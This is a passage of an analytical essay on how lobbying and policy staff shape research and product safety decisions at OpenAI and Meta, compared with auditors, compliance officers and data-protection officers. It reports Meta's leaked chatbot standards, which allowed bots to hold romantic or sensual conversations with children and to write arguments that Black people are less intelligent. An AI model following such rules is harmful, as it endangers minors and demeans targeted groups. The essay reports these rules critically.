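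Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which also relied on WIRED, his internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other retellings are blunter. Futurism's *Closed Book* says the team was acting as its employer's "propaganda arm". The milder version is safer to rely on because it stays closest to the words WIRED's sources quoted.

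Even in that version, the message matters more than an anonymous complaint because a named economist wrote it for colleagues who knew the team and would have noticed an exaggeration. Cunningham could evidently publish some work at OpenAI. He co-wrote research there on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a profile by METR, the non-profit AI evaluator he joined afterwards. The quoted words describe a general pressure and don't identify a paper that anybody blocked.

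WIRED's other evidence was anonymous. Four sources said at least two economists had left out of frustration over what they could publish. Insiders and outside experts said that OpenAI had grown warier of work on economic harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive findings, such as its report that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

An honest team might still publish good news first, because this kind is easier to measure. Workers can say in a survey how much time they saved last week, whereas job losses may take years to appear in the data and have many possible causes. That would explain an early run of positive papers, but not why economists resigned.

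After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff in a message seen by WIRED that he did not think the company should avoid hard subjects. But because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, he argued, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should fix the problems its researchers find, or that researchers should consider how a finding will affect OpenAI before they publish it. Staff who already suspected the second would have found little in the message to reassure them.

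OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team did rigorous analysis of disruption as well as benefits. Both sides could be right about the facts, since a company can hire more economists and still steer them towards a narrower set of questions.

### Five subjects that reportedly lost priority

The most specific allegations came in April 2026, in the journalist Jasmine Sun's New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* Sun (2026) wrote that, according to multiple sources, Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" research that could produce unflattering results. The subjects were AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane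 instead focused the company's economic message on concrete benefits, such as jobs and growth from its data centres.

One employee who had worked with Lehane told Sun that Lehane would refuse to release a paper about a negative aspect of AI "until we have a solution for it". Lehane described his approach differently, saying he wanted the economists to "inform smart public-policy making" rather than do "niche" academic work.

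In the quoted reply, Lehane defends choosing research by its usefulness, and any head of research has to choose somehow. But usefulness to policy is an awkward standard for an executive whose company wants particular policies. For example, a study of AI's environmental impact would not be niche to a town deciding whether to approve a data centre.

The alleged rule about solutions is reasonable in some fields. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a browser usually tells its maker and waits for a repair before publishing, because publishing early would help criminals. The researcher often sets a deadline so that the maker can't stall. But reporting that fewer women than men use a chatbot doesn't help anyone commit a crime. If AI puts people out of work, governments will need to find much of the solution, and they can start sooner if they hear about the problem sooner.

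Saunders wrote in *AI Politics 13*, a commentary on the essay, that Lehane had "killed or sidelined" the research, and argued that OpenAI had chosen not to publish data it had. This goes further than Sun did. She referred to projects that "could" produce unflattering results, which suggests that some had not yet produced any. Dropping a planned study and withholding a finished one both keep the public uninformed, but only withholding involves hiding a known result. Saunders also conceded that reasonable researchers might object to long-run forecasts about such a new technology.

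Sun wrote in jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China* that her reporting took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews, though most of them must have been about her main subject, AI and jobs. Some of WIRED's four sources could also be among hers. If so, the two articles partly report the same people's complaint.

There is also evidence against a ban on publishing bad news. In a white paper on industrial policy that April, OpenAI called for strong measures against the concentration of wealth and power in companies like itself, including higher taxes on capital gains and a public wealth fund. The same month, QOSHE's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* (2026) praised a new OpenAI paper on how to tell which jobs AI is most likely to automate, redesign or expand. The company was by then willing to discuss job losses in public. That fits the rule the employee described,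 since the company now had solutions to offer, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that a young research team needed time to produce results.

### Outside economists and the "review path"

In June 2026, less than six weeks after Sun's essay, OpenAI invited outside researchers to study AI's economic effects using data about how people use its products. The programme, the Economic Research Exchange, offers each project a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for a research assistant. The questions OpenAI (2026) suggests in its call for proposals overlap with some of the subjects on Sun's list.

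| Subject that reportedly lost priority | Nearest question in the June 2026 call |
|---|---|
| Gender gap in ChatGPT use | Who is not benefiting from AI, and why? |
| Urban-rural divide in ChatGPT use | Who is not benefiting from AI, and why? |
| How ChatGPT guides career decisions | How does exposure to AI change students' career preparation? |
| Environmental impact of AI | None |
| Long-run economic forecasts | None |

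The match is loose. A study of students' choices could leave out what ChatGPT advises them to do. OpenAI described its list as incomplete, so an economist could have proposed a study of the environment. But projects last no more than a year, and the programme prefers evidence from usage data, which suits neither of the last two subjects. Some of the other questions, such as which jobs AI is displacing and whether AI concentrates markets in a few firms, could easily embarrass the company.

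Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists, use the data under a non-disclosure agreement, and arrange publication through "the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says this coordination will ensure "accuracy, privacy protection, legal compliance, and appropriate context". The first three are easy to defend, since usage data could expose private facts about millions of people. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer, and Google's manager could have used the same words to ask for a positive tone.

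The call does not say who runs the review, whether the reviewers can refuse permission, or how long they may take. The guarantee would be stronger if OpenAI limited the review to privacy and legal problems and let researchers publish after, say, 60 days.

OpenAI doesn't decide outsiders' promotions, which gives them one advantage over Cunningham. The first group, named on OpenAI's website, consists of 14 individuals or small teams, including professors at Berkeley, Columbia and Yale. A professor with a secure post can complain publicly about an unreasonable edit, although one who hopes for more data may prefer not to.

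### A policy boss or ordinary caution?

None of the OpenAI studies was a safety test, and a company that shelves a paper on the gender gap may still test its models honestly. Google's bias studies and OpenAI's work on career advice are closer to ethics review because they concern how a product affects its users. An executive who can discourage a study like that could presumably discourage an internal memo on the same subject, though neither case shows that this happened.

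The Google case also makes it harder to blame the placement of research and policy in one division, because Gebru and Mitchell worked in research, as did the executive who defended the decision about Gebru's paper. Moving OpenAI's economists out of global affairs might therefore achieve little if they still had to send every draft to the policy team for comment. OpenAI has also had disputes with other researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (October 2026) reported that three former employees accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

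Sun found researchers at Anthropic less afraid to publish bad results, such as a paper on users who let Claude make personal decisions for them and often regretted it. Some of this openness suits the company. A worrying paper about jobs supports the prediction of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear by 2030. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to influence regulation. But even though Anthropic makes much of its money from a coding tool, it also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used AI coding tools were not much faster and understood their work less well.

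The comparison suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. An ordinarily cautious company will worry about any embarrassing paper, including one that would only hurt sales. A lobbyist in charge of research has more reason to worry about findings that would hurt the current campaign, and might be happy to publish an alarming one that helps it, as Anthropic's policy division was when it ran the red team. If OpenAI's economists could freely publish work that embarrassed the sales staff but not work that embarrassed the lobbyists, that would suggest the reporting line was the cause.

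Comparing publication rates over time would also help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's economists published 8 of every 10 unfavourable findings before they moved under a policy executive, and 4 of every 10 afterwards. If researchers elsewhere in the company went from 8 to 5 over the same period, growing caution across the company would explain about three of the four lost papers, and the move at most one. This comparison could still mislead at OpenAI, because public fear of job losses grew after the economists moved and would have made their subject more sensitive whoever managed them. The comparison also requires a full list of projects, including abandoned ones, which only the company could supply.

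Correspondence would be even better evidence. If global affairs asked for a delay the week before a hearing and dropped its objection the week after, the motive would be fairly clear. If the objections came from other economists and concerned sample sizes, Lehane's account would look much stronger. For Google, even knowing which department the reviewers worked in would help.

The Exchange may produce some evidence sooner, because its shortest projects run for two to six months and the first results could appear by early 2027. OpenAI has published the researchers' names, so anyone can count how many of the 14 projects lead to a paper and ask the researchers on the other projects what happened.

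## Has the policy side changed decisions about products at Meta?

Leaked documents from Meta, called Facebook until 2021, show public policy staff objecting to particular changes in how Facebook worked, and the company then dropping or weakening several of them. This evidence is more specific than the evidence from Google, where it is hard to tell which department softened scientists' papers. Meta's policy staff also approved rules that let its AI chatbots talk romantically with children, but messages filed in court suggest that resistance to safeguards came from the executives building the product.

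At Meta, content policy staff write the rules on what users may post, while public policy staff handle relations with governments. In 2020 both groups belonged to the same organisation, and several employees wanted to separate them.

### Five departments for every ranking change

In 2017 and 2018, Facebook's engineers and data scientists studied whether its software was turning people against one another, which was effectively internal ethics review. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) quotes an earlier presentation, from 2016, according to which Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. A task force called Common Ground and several new "integrity teams" proposed fixes.

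Every significant fix to how posts were ranked needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Staff called the process "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments couldn't agree, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy and a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, was central to the vetting.

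People at Facebook gave two reasons for the process. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set it up, told the reporters that overzealous engineers might have let their politics influence the platform. The day after the article appeared, Rosen (2020) wrote in the company's official reply, *Investments to Fight Polarization*, that the process answered criticism that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products. Shepard's reason better explains why lobbyists took part, because it is about politics in particular, while Rosen's would justify bringing in almost any sceptical outsider.

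### Sparing Sharing, step by step

Facebook's ranking software gave more influence to people who used the site more. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average, and some were active for 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were run by bots or by people working in shifts.

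In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system and led the integrity team for Facebook's news feed, began pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. His team's proposal, "Sparing Sharing", would have limited the spread of posts that these users disproportionately favoured. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and the kind of manipulation Russia had attempted in the 2016 election.

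Kaplan and other senior executives objected. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to sell cookies. He later said he didn't remember the example, but that he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. The dispute went to Zuckerberg, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80%, and asked them not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year. He said executives had thought too narrowly about how such changes would affect American politics.

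Kaplan's objection was reasonable, since plenty of devoted users are not trolls. But cutting the weighting by 80% protects the bots as much as the Girl Scouts, whereas an exemption for small local groups would have protected the scouts and left the rest of the measure intact. The decision looks more like a compromise between departments than an answer to his objection.

There was also a political objection. Some of the integrity proposals would have affected conservative users and publishers more than others, at a time when conservatives were accusing Facebook of bias. Uribe agreed about the effect in the United States but said it was the opposite in other countries.

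Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that negative reviews from the policy team stopped a system for classifying extremely polarised content, and that the Eat Your Veggies process stopped a plan to suppress clickbait about politics more than other clickbait.

A process with this many approvals would block many proposals even if nobody cared about politics. If each of five departments objected to one proposal in five, for unrelated reasons, only about a third would pass (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The number of blocked proposals is therefore weak evidence of the policy team's influence. Accounts from people involved, who named the policy team as the objector, are better evidence, though many of these people were anonymous and some had presumably lost the argument.

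Rosen complained that the article relied on "a couple of isolated initiatives" and ignored dozens of changes that Facebook's research had informed, such as ranking posts from friends and family above news. That is a good answer to the charge that Facebook did nothing about polarisation, but Rosen did not dispute the article's account of how Sparing Sharing shrank.

### Exceptions for publishers and politicians

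Policy staff also influenced individual cases, often less formally. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a note a departing Facebook employee posted internally in December 2020, collected examples. Facebook could label a publisher a "repeat offender" for spreading misinformation. In early 2020, public policy staff challenged a number of these labels, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers. In one challenge, they described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly about bias.

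The note describes a 2019 case in more detail. The anti-abortion page Live Action posted a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary, and an outside fact-checker rated it false. The page lobbied Facebook, and Republican senators complained. Facebook then ruled the video ineligible for fact-checking, under a draft policy that it apparently never released. The fact-checkers' own network later investigated and upheld the rating, but found that the checkers should have disclosed their ties to an advocacy group.

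So the complaint had some merit. Policy staff who pass on senators' complaints will sometimes pass on a good one. The treatment was unfair because a page with the same complaint but no senators behind it would probably have waited much longer.

In India, the head of public policy opposed designating a politician who had posted hate speech as a "dangerous individual". A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that she had raised the political fallout, but said her opposition wasn't the sole factor. The next month, the head of Facebook India insisted in PTI's *Facebook non-partisan, politically neutral* (2020) that the content policy team was "separate and independent". A year later the company went further, saying it didn't consider politics in its decisions, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Politics Guided Facebook's Decision Making* (2021). That is hard to reconcile with the spokesman's statement,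 which implied that the policy head's opposition was one factor in the Indian case.

Kaplan has denied favouring anyone. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* quotes him as saying that he had "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers", whatever their views, and that no whitelist had ever exempted publishers from the misinformation rules. But the leaked examples could have happened without a whitelist, since policy staff could achieve much the same result by challenging one label at a time.

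### The proposals for a firewall

By 2020, employees were asking for the structure to change. In June the leader of Facebook's civic integrity work argued that content policy staff had to apply clear and consistent rules but also plan for how governments would react. In another comment quoted in the December note, an employee said many content policy colleagues felt pressure to match their recommendations to policymakers' interests. The Irish Times reported that a September memo called for a "firewall" around content moderation. Its author wrote that some directors wanted to formally exclude political considerations.

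Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, had argued publicly in May that it was very hard to follow abstract principles while also being measured on keeping politicians from regulating or investigating the company. He added that Facebook generally chose its local policy heads outside the United States from people close to the ruling party. He wanted different vice-presidents to represent the two interests, with the one arguing for principle "winning more than their share".

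The December note similarly proposed that public policy staff keep their relationships with politicians and explain Facebook's decisions, but not make them. Its author said the company already handled advertising policy roughly this way, and a commenter pointed out that Twitter put the two functions in separate reporting lines. The September memo had cited Twitter and Google as companies with more distinct safety teams. Google has since moved most of its central reviewers into the division that lobbies.

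Defenders of the existing arrangement said policy staff supplied translation, an understanding of local politics and warnings about regulation. The note's author thought an independent team could supply most of that. But one colleague worried that the firewall "could hasten our own demise", because angry governments might tax the company or break it up, ending whatever good it did. That fear is not silly, but it is also an argument for giving in to whichever politicians are most threatening.

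A firewall might even make a lobbyist's job easier. The author suspected that politicians routinely asked Facebook for special treatment, and a policy team that helps decide cases has something to offer them. A lobbyist with no say in those cases could truthfully tell a minister that someone else makes the decision.

Fidji Simo, then head of the Facebook app, told employees in 2020 that the company was working on a small internal oversight board. A year later, Facebook declined to tell the Financial Times the outcome of any talks about separating the teams.

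Facebook had also created an external Oversight Board, which can make binding decisions about individual posts and recommend changes to policy. In 2022 the Board examined cross-check, a system that gives posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra review before Facebook removes them. It recommended that the people reviewing posts of public importance not report to the public policy or government relations teams. Meta said it would implement this "in part". It promised better guardrails against bias but made no commitment about reporting lines. It also described public policy as "just one of many organizations consulted".

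Meta was more accommodating about the list of users who qualified for cross-check. Its operations staff already managed that list and reported to different managers than public policy staff did. Meta wrote that separate reporting structures "help to ensure review is independent from political or economic influence", which was also Stamos's view. But in the same reply, Meta said that policy staff were still consulted on cross-check decisions and that all teams ultimately had the same leadership.

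Clegg (2021) reported in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, a post updated in March 2023, that Meta had accepted 11 of the 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five and was still considering one. As president of global affairs, Nick Clegg was responsible for lobbying, and he also announced how far Meta would go in keeping lobbying out of these decisions.

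Kaplan succeeded him in January 2025. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reported that Zuckerberg soon announced new moderation policies, including more political content in users' feeds, and that Kaplan, the company's chief lobbyist, discussed them on the television programme *Fox & Friends*.

### The chatbot standards

Meta's rules for AI raise a different problem, because the policy staff's known contribution was to approve them. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, reported that the document ran to more than 200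 pages and stated that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

The standards allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a bot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to make up a story about a living British royal's health if it added that the story was untrue.

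Meta confirmed the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that enforcement of those policies had been inconsistent. Stone said Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the new version.

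If Stone was right, lawyers, policy staff and engineers all approved a document that contradicted Meta's own policies on children. Otherwise, they approved what Meta intended. The first explanation reflects better on the company's motives, but it also means that joint approval failed to catch the mistake.

The rules may have looked more normal to the people who approved them than to the public. Much of the document reads like rules for moderating users' posts, which separate bad material from worse. It allowed an image of adults punching each other, for example, but not gore. Staff who had spent years deciding which posts to remove could easily have applied the same approach to a chatbot that writes to children. But letting a user post troubling material is different from producing it, Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters.

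The document was stricter about Taylor Swift, requiring the bot to refuse sexualised pictures of her and suggesting that it answer one such request with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. One might expect legal and policy reviewers to take particular care over a celebrity who can sue, but a couple of examples from 200 pages are weak evidence that they did.

### What the safety staff had said

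In January 2026, a court released internal Meta documents from a lawsuit that New Mexico's attorney general had brought against the company over harm to children. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created romantic under-age characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*. Writing child-safety rules is much closer to review than to lobbying, even though Sinha's title includes the word "policy".

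Zuckerberg did not want minors to have explicit conversations with the bots, but he rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the filing, so his views come second-hand. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking". A plaintiff's selection of messages will favour the plaintiff, but Meta has the rest and could publish some of them.

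A jury later found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta’s Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice put the total at $942 million, a $375 million penalty plus $567 million for young people's mental health, and also reported five years of court-supervised reform. The case covered Meta's social media platforms broadly, so the verdict and the sums don't show what the jury thought of the chatbots.

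### The dispute over research on children

Other states have accused Meta of hiding what its own researchers found. When Tennessee's trial opened in July 2026, the state's attorney general told jurors that employees had learned about harm to teenagers from a systematic research programme, but that the public "warning never came" (Law360, *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*). In a separate case brought by four states, a lawyer for Meta said the company "takes seriously and tries to act on" children's mental health. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Meta defends its child safety efforts*, listed measures such as warnings on searches about self-harm and limits on adults' private messages to teenagers. Critics replied that many of the protections don't work.

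The role of Meta's lawyers is also in dispute. During the four-state trial, the states asked the judge to make Meta re-examine every document it had withheld as confidential legal advice. According to Law360's *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*, their lawyer argued that Meta had described the wrong legal standard for one document and that it was "logically impossible" for the mistake to be confined to that one. This is an opposing lawyer's argument, and a company can misapply the standard without trying to hide research. But the dispute shows that outsiders may have to go to court to learn whether a company was entitled to claim privilege.

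Meta agreed during the trial to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The settlement concerned claims about social media addiction, not chatbots.

### Why joint approval can fail

Facebook's approval process for ranking changes made safety measures hard to introduce, since each extra approval a fix needs is another chance for someone to block it. Extra approvals should also help stop risky new products, because any department can reject them, but Meta's chatbot standards went through with multiple departments' approval.

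One likely reason is that each department relied on the others. Suppose three departments must approve a document that contains a terrible rule, and each has a 50% chance of noticing the rule if it reads the document carefully. If all three read carefully and independently, they will all miss the rule only 12.5% of the time. But if the lawyers check only for illegality, the engineers check only that the rules are workable, and the policy staff assume that the ethicist has read the section on children, each department is less likely to notice the rule. If each department's chance falls to 10%, the rule gets through 73% of the time. A single careful reader who knew that the decision was theirs would miss it 50% of the time.

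No published account shows how carefully Meta's approvers read the document or whether any of them objected. But the list of approvers doesn't identify anyone whose job was to refuse approval. With Sparing Sharing, Kaplan had a clear reason to object and was willing to take the dispute to Zuckerberg. Children who might use a chatbot needed someone as stubborn as Kaplan to argue for them. Sinha and Davis seem to have tried to do that, but they were arguing with the people building the product.

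The informal cases need a different remedy, because staff whose department no longer has formal approval power can still file a request about a publisher's label or call a colleague. Meta left that possibility open when it kept policy staff as consultants on cross-check. Written requests would at least leave a record of who asked for what.

Separate reporting lines wouldn't have settled the hardest cases either, because those went to Zuckerberg, but they might have changed what reached him. A content policy chief with no lobbying duties could have brought him a stronger version of Sparing Sharing, though he could still have cut it by 80%. Douek (2022) supports looking at these earlier stages, arguing in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that regulators should pay less attention to individual posts and more to the decisions a company makes long before anyone posts. A reviewer in Jotwell,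 an online journal of legal scholarship, took this to include protecting moderation staff from departments with "contrary motivations".

Keeping policy staff out altogether would deprive a company of their knowledge of what the public and its representatives will tolerate. Romantic chatbots for children are a clear example, because a lobbyist who imagined reading the rule aloud to a Senate committee would have struck it out. Ground News, which compiles other outlets' stories, reports that Clegg warned that sexualised AI companions were unwise. If that is right, Meta released the companions despite a policy executive's warning.

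## How do auditors, compliance officers and data-protection officers handle the same conflict?

The Facebook employees who wanted a firewall in 2020 were asking for something older professions already had. Auditors, compliance officers and data-protection officers all judge organisations that pay them. American rules forbid an auditor to lobby for a company whose accounts it checks. European law forbids an organisation to give its data-protection officer a second job that conflicts with the first. Compliance officers have weaker protection, mostly official advice, and lawyers still disagree about whether separating them from the legal department helps.

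### Compliance officers and the general counsel

Compliance officers check that a company obeys the law and its own rules. If the company breaks the law, its chief in-house lawyer, the general counsel, has to defend it. Both jobs require knowing the law well, so companies have often put the compliance officer in the legal department.

Suppose the compliance officer of a hospital group finds signs that one clinic has overcharged Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. She wants to check the bills at all 40 clinics. The general counsel would rather start with that one clinic, because anything she finds could become evidence against the group. That is sensible advice from a defence lawyer, but if he is also her manager, he can settle the matter before the chief executive learns that they disagreed.

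The inspector general of the US health department, whose office pursues fraud against programmes like Medicare, issued guidance in November 2023 that a compliance officer "should not lead or report to the entity's legal or financial functions" (quoted by Corporate Compliance Insights). Under the guidance, the officer should report directly to the chief executive or the board, and should not give legal or financial advice or supervise anyone who does. *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes this as a longstanding position that the office had rarely stated so firmly.

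The guidance is only advice, as Law360's *HHS Publishes New Federal Compliance Guidelines* (2023) pointed out, but the inspector general can impose the same terms on a company that is in trouble. In September 2009 the drugmaker Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle charges that it had illegally promoted medicines, including the painkiller Bextra, for unapproved uses. As part of the settlement, it signed a five-year agreement with the inspector general that required its chief compliance officer to report to the chief executive and make regular reports to the board's audit committee. The compliance officer could not be the general counsel or the chief financial officer, or work under either of them.

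Federal prosecutors take a more flexible view. How they treat a company depends partly on how good its compliance programme was, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for them to ask. This edition is still the one on the department's *Corporate Enforcement* page. One of its three basic questions is whether the programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". More detailed questions cover where the company houses its compliance staff, how their pay and rank compare with those of other departments, and whether they can meet directors without senior managers present. Prosecutors judge each case individually, so a company can leave compliance under the general counsel and try to persuade them that it works.

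Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult when they fine a convicted company, giving the head of compliance direct access to the board can reduce the fine. An effective compliance programme takes three points off the company's culpability score, but the company normally loses that credit if a senior executive took part in the crime. Since 2010, it has been able to keep the credit if the head of compliance reports directly to the board or a board committee, the programme caught the crime before outsiders did, the company promptly told the authorities, and nobody running the programme was involved.

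Suppose a large company faces a base fine of $50 million and has a culpability score of 10. The guidelines then suggest a fine of $100 million to $200 million. With a score of 7, the range falls to $70 million to $140 million. If a company's executives have committed a crime, having a compliance officer with direct access to the board could therefore lower the suggested fine by at least $30 million.

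An officer in the legal department qualifies if they have the authority to speak to the board in person, promptly about any suspected crime and at least once a year about the whole programme. The guidelines therefore let a general counsel manage the officer day to day, which the health department's inspector general advises against. The general counsel could then decide whether the officer gets a pay rise, even without the power to stop the officer's reports to the board.

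Some American organisations evidently ignore the stricter advice. In *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel*, Kusserow (2023) put the share of organisations where lawyers oversee the compliance officer at 15% and called the practice unacceptable. He is a former inspector general of the health department whose firm advises on compliance, so he has both relevant experience and a commercial interest. A practitioner writing in Compliance Today (2024) had heard of more and more compliance leaders being "pushed underneath general counsel".

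### The case for staying together

Michele DeStefano, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, have argued against a compulsory split. They think it can leave compliance officers with less information and influence, and weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility.

Lawyers often hear about trouble early, because executives ask them for advice before doing something risky. A compliance officer who works with those lawyers will hear about it too, while one in a separate department may not find out until an audit. Google's reviewers similarly worried that they would learn about problems later if they left DeepMind.

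General counsels also attend the meetings where the company makes its big decisions. Heineman wanted them to guard the company's integrity as well as be partners to its executives, and a compliance officer who works for someone like that has a powerful ally. An officer who reports to a general counsel who sees the chief executive every day may achieve more than one who reports directly to the chief executive but gets only ten minutes a quarter, even though the direct report looks more important on an organisation chart.

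DeStefano worries that once ethics belongs to another department, a company's lawyers can tell themselves that their only task is to say what the law allows. The company might then gain one independent critic while 50 other people stop feeling obliged to object. Meta's chatbot standards are a possible example of this failure, since several departments approved them and each may have relied on the others.

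Heineman ended his career at General Electric in charge of both law and public affairs, much like Kent Walker's job at Google. He thought a good general counsel could manage the combination, and he may well have done so himself. But a rule about reporting lines also has to work under an average or bad general counsel, because the compliance officer needs protection most when the general counsel is the problem.

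The argument about information is weaker, because departments can share case files without sharing a manager, and the inspector general's advice doesn't prevent that. The loss of influence is harder to avoid. The best remedy is probably the one in the Sentencing Guidelines, a right to speak to directors that management can't take away, though it only helps if the directors listen.

### An audit firm that lobbied for its clients

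An outside auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. In 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, punished the accounting firm Ernst & Young for lobbying on behalf of two companies it audited.

Washington Council EY, which became an Ernst & Young subsidiary in 2000, did the lobbying, according to Bricker Graydon's *SEC fines Ernst & Young for illegal lobbying*. According to the SEC (2014), the subsidiary sent congressional staff letters, signed by a client's senior executive, that urged Congress to pass certain legislation. It asked staff to insert wording that would help a client's business, and once marked up a draft bill with a client's own language. It also met staff to try to defeat a bill that would have hurt a client, and asked third parties to approach a senator about an amendment a client wanted.

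None of this would be unusual for an ordinary lobbying firm. Fox Business' *Ernst & Young paying $4M to settle SEC charges over lobbying Congress* reported that it all happened before 2009 and that the SEC did not name the companies or the legislation, so the public never learned what the bills were about.

The SEC objected that the lobbying made Ernst & Young an advocate for companies it was supposed to judge. To decide whether an auditor is independent, the SEC considers whether a service would have the auditor check its own work, act as the client's manager, share the client's interests or argue the client's case. Ernst & Young had repeatedly called itself "independent" in its audit reports on the two companies, so the SEC found that the firm had broken Rule 2-02(b)(1) of Regulation S-X, which governs what an auditor's report must state, and had caused violations of the law on company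 reporting.

Lobbying for a client might affect a firm's audit of that client. Suppose an audit firm's lobbyists tell Congress in spring that a new tax would cost a client $200 million. In autumn, the firm's auditors check the client's own estimate of the same tax and find that $120 million looks more realistic. The auditors can still insist on the lower figure, but doing so would show that their firm had misled Congress, and it would annoy a client that pays the firm for both lobbying and auditing.

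The SEC did not find that anything like this had happened. According to Davis Polk's *SEC Fines Accounting Firm for Auditor Independence Violations*, there was no apparent effect on the two companies' financial statements, and the SEC brought no case against the companies. It fined Ernst & Young for putting itself in a position where its judgement might suffer. A preventive rule like this makes sense when outsiders would struggle to recognise a softened verdict. In the disputes over Google's research papers, even journalists with access to drafts and correspondence couldn't always tell who had wanted a change or why.

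The lobbyists worked in a separate subsidiary, but that was no defence either, because the SEC looked at the firm as a whole. Leicht expects a hostile senator to look at Anthropic in much the same way.

Ernst & Young paid $4.07 million in total. It gave up $1.24 million and paid about $352,000 in interest and a penalty of $2.48 million, twice the sum it gave up. The firm already had a written policy on legislative work for audit clients, but had given the subsidiary no formal in-person training tailored to it. In 2012, while still under investigation or soon to be, the firm voluntarily restricted such work, and the SEC gave it credit for that.

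Auditors still have a large conflict of interest, because the company they check pays their fees. American law reduces this conflict by having a board committee, rather than managers, hire a listed company's auditor. Regulators accept the fees because somebody has to pay for the audit, but no audit requires lobbying. Similarly, an AI company that wants internal reviewers has to employ them, but it doesn't have to put them under its head of lobbying.

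### Data-protection officers with second jobs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data-protection officer. The officer advises the organisation on privacy law, checks that it complies, and deals with the regulator. The organisation may not give the officer instructions about these tasks, or dismiss or penalise them for doing the work. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

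Data-protection officers may have other duties, as long as these "do not result in a conflict of interests". An organisation that breaks the rules on these officers risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In April 2020 the Belgian regulator fined Proximus, the country's largest telecoms company, €50,000 under this rule. AKD's *The Belgian Data Protection Authority fines Proximus for DPO’s conflicting functions* (2020) explains that Proximus had given the job of data-protection officer to its head of compliance, risk management and internal audit. The regulator noticed the conflict while looking into the company's security arrangements, after Proximus had reported a data breach as the law required. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO* (2020), the breach itself led to no penalty.

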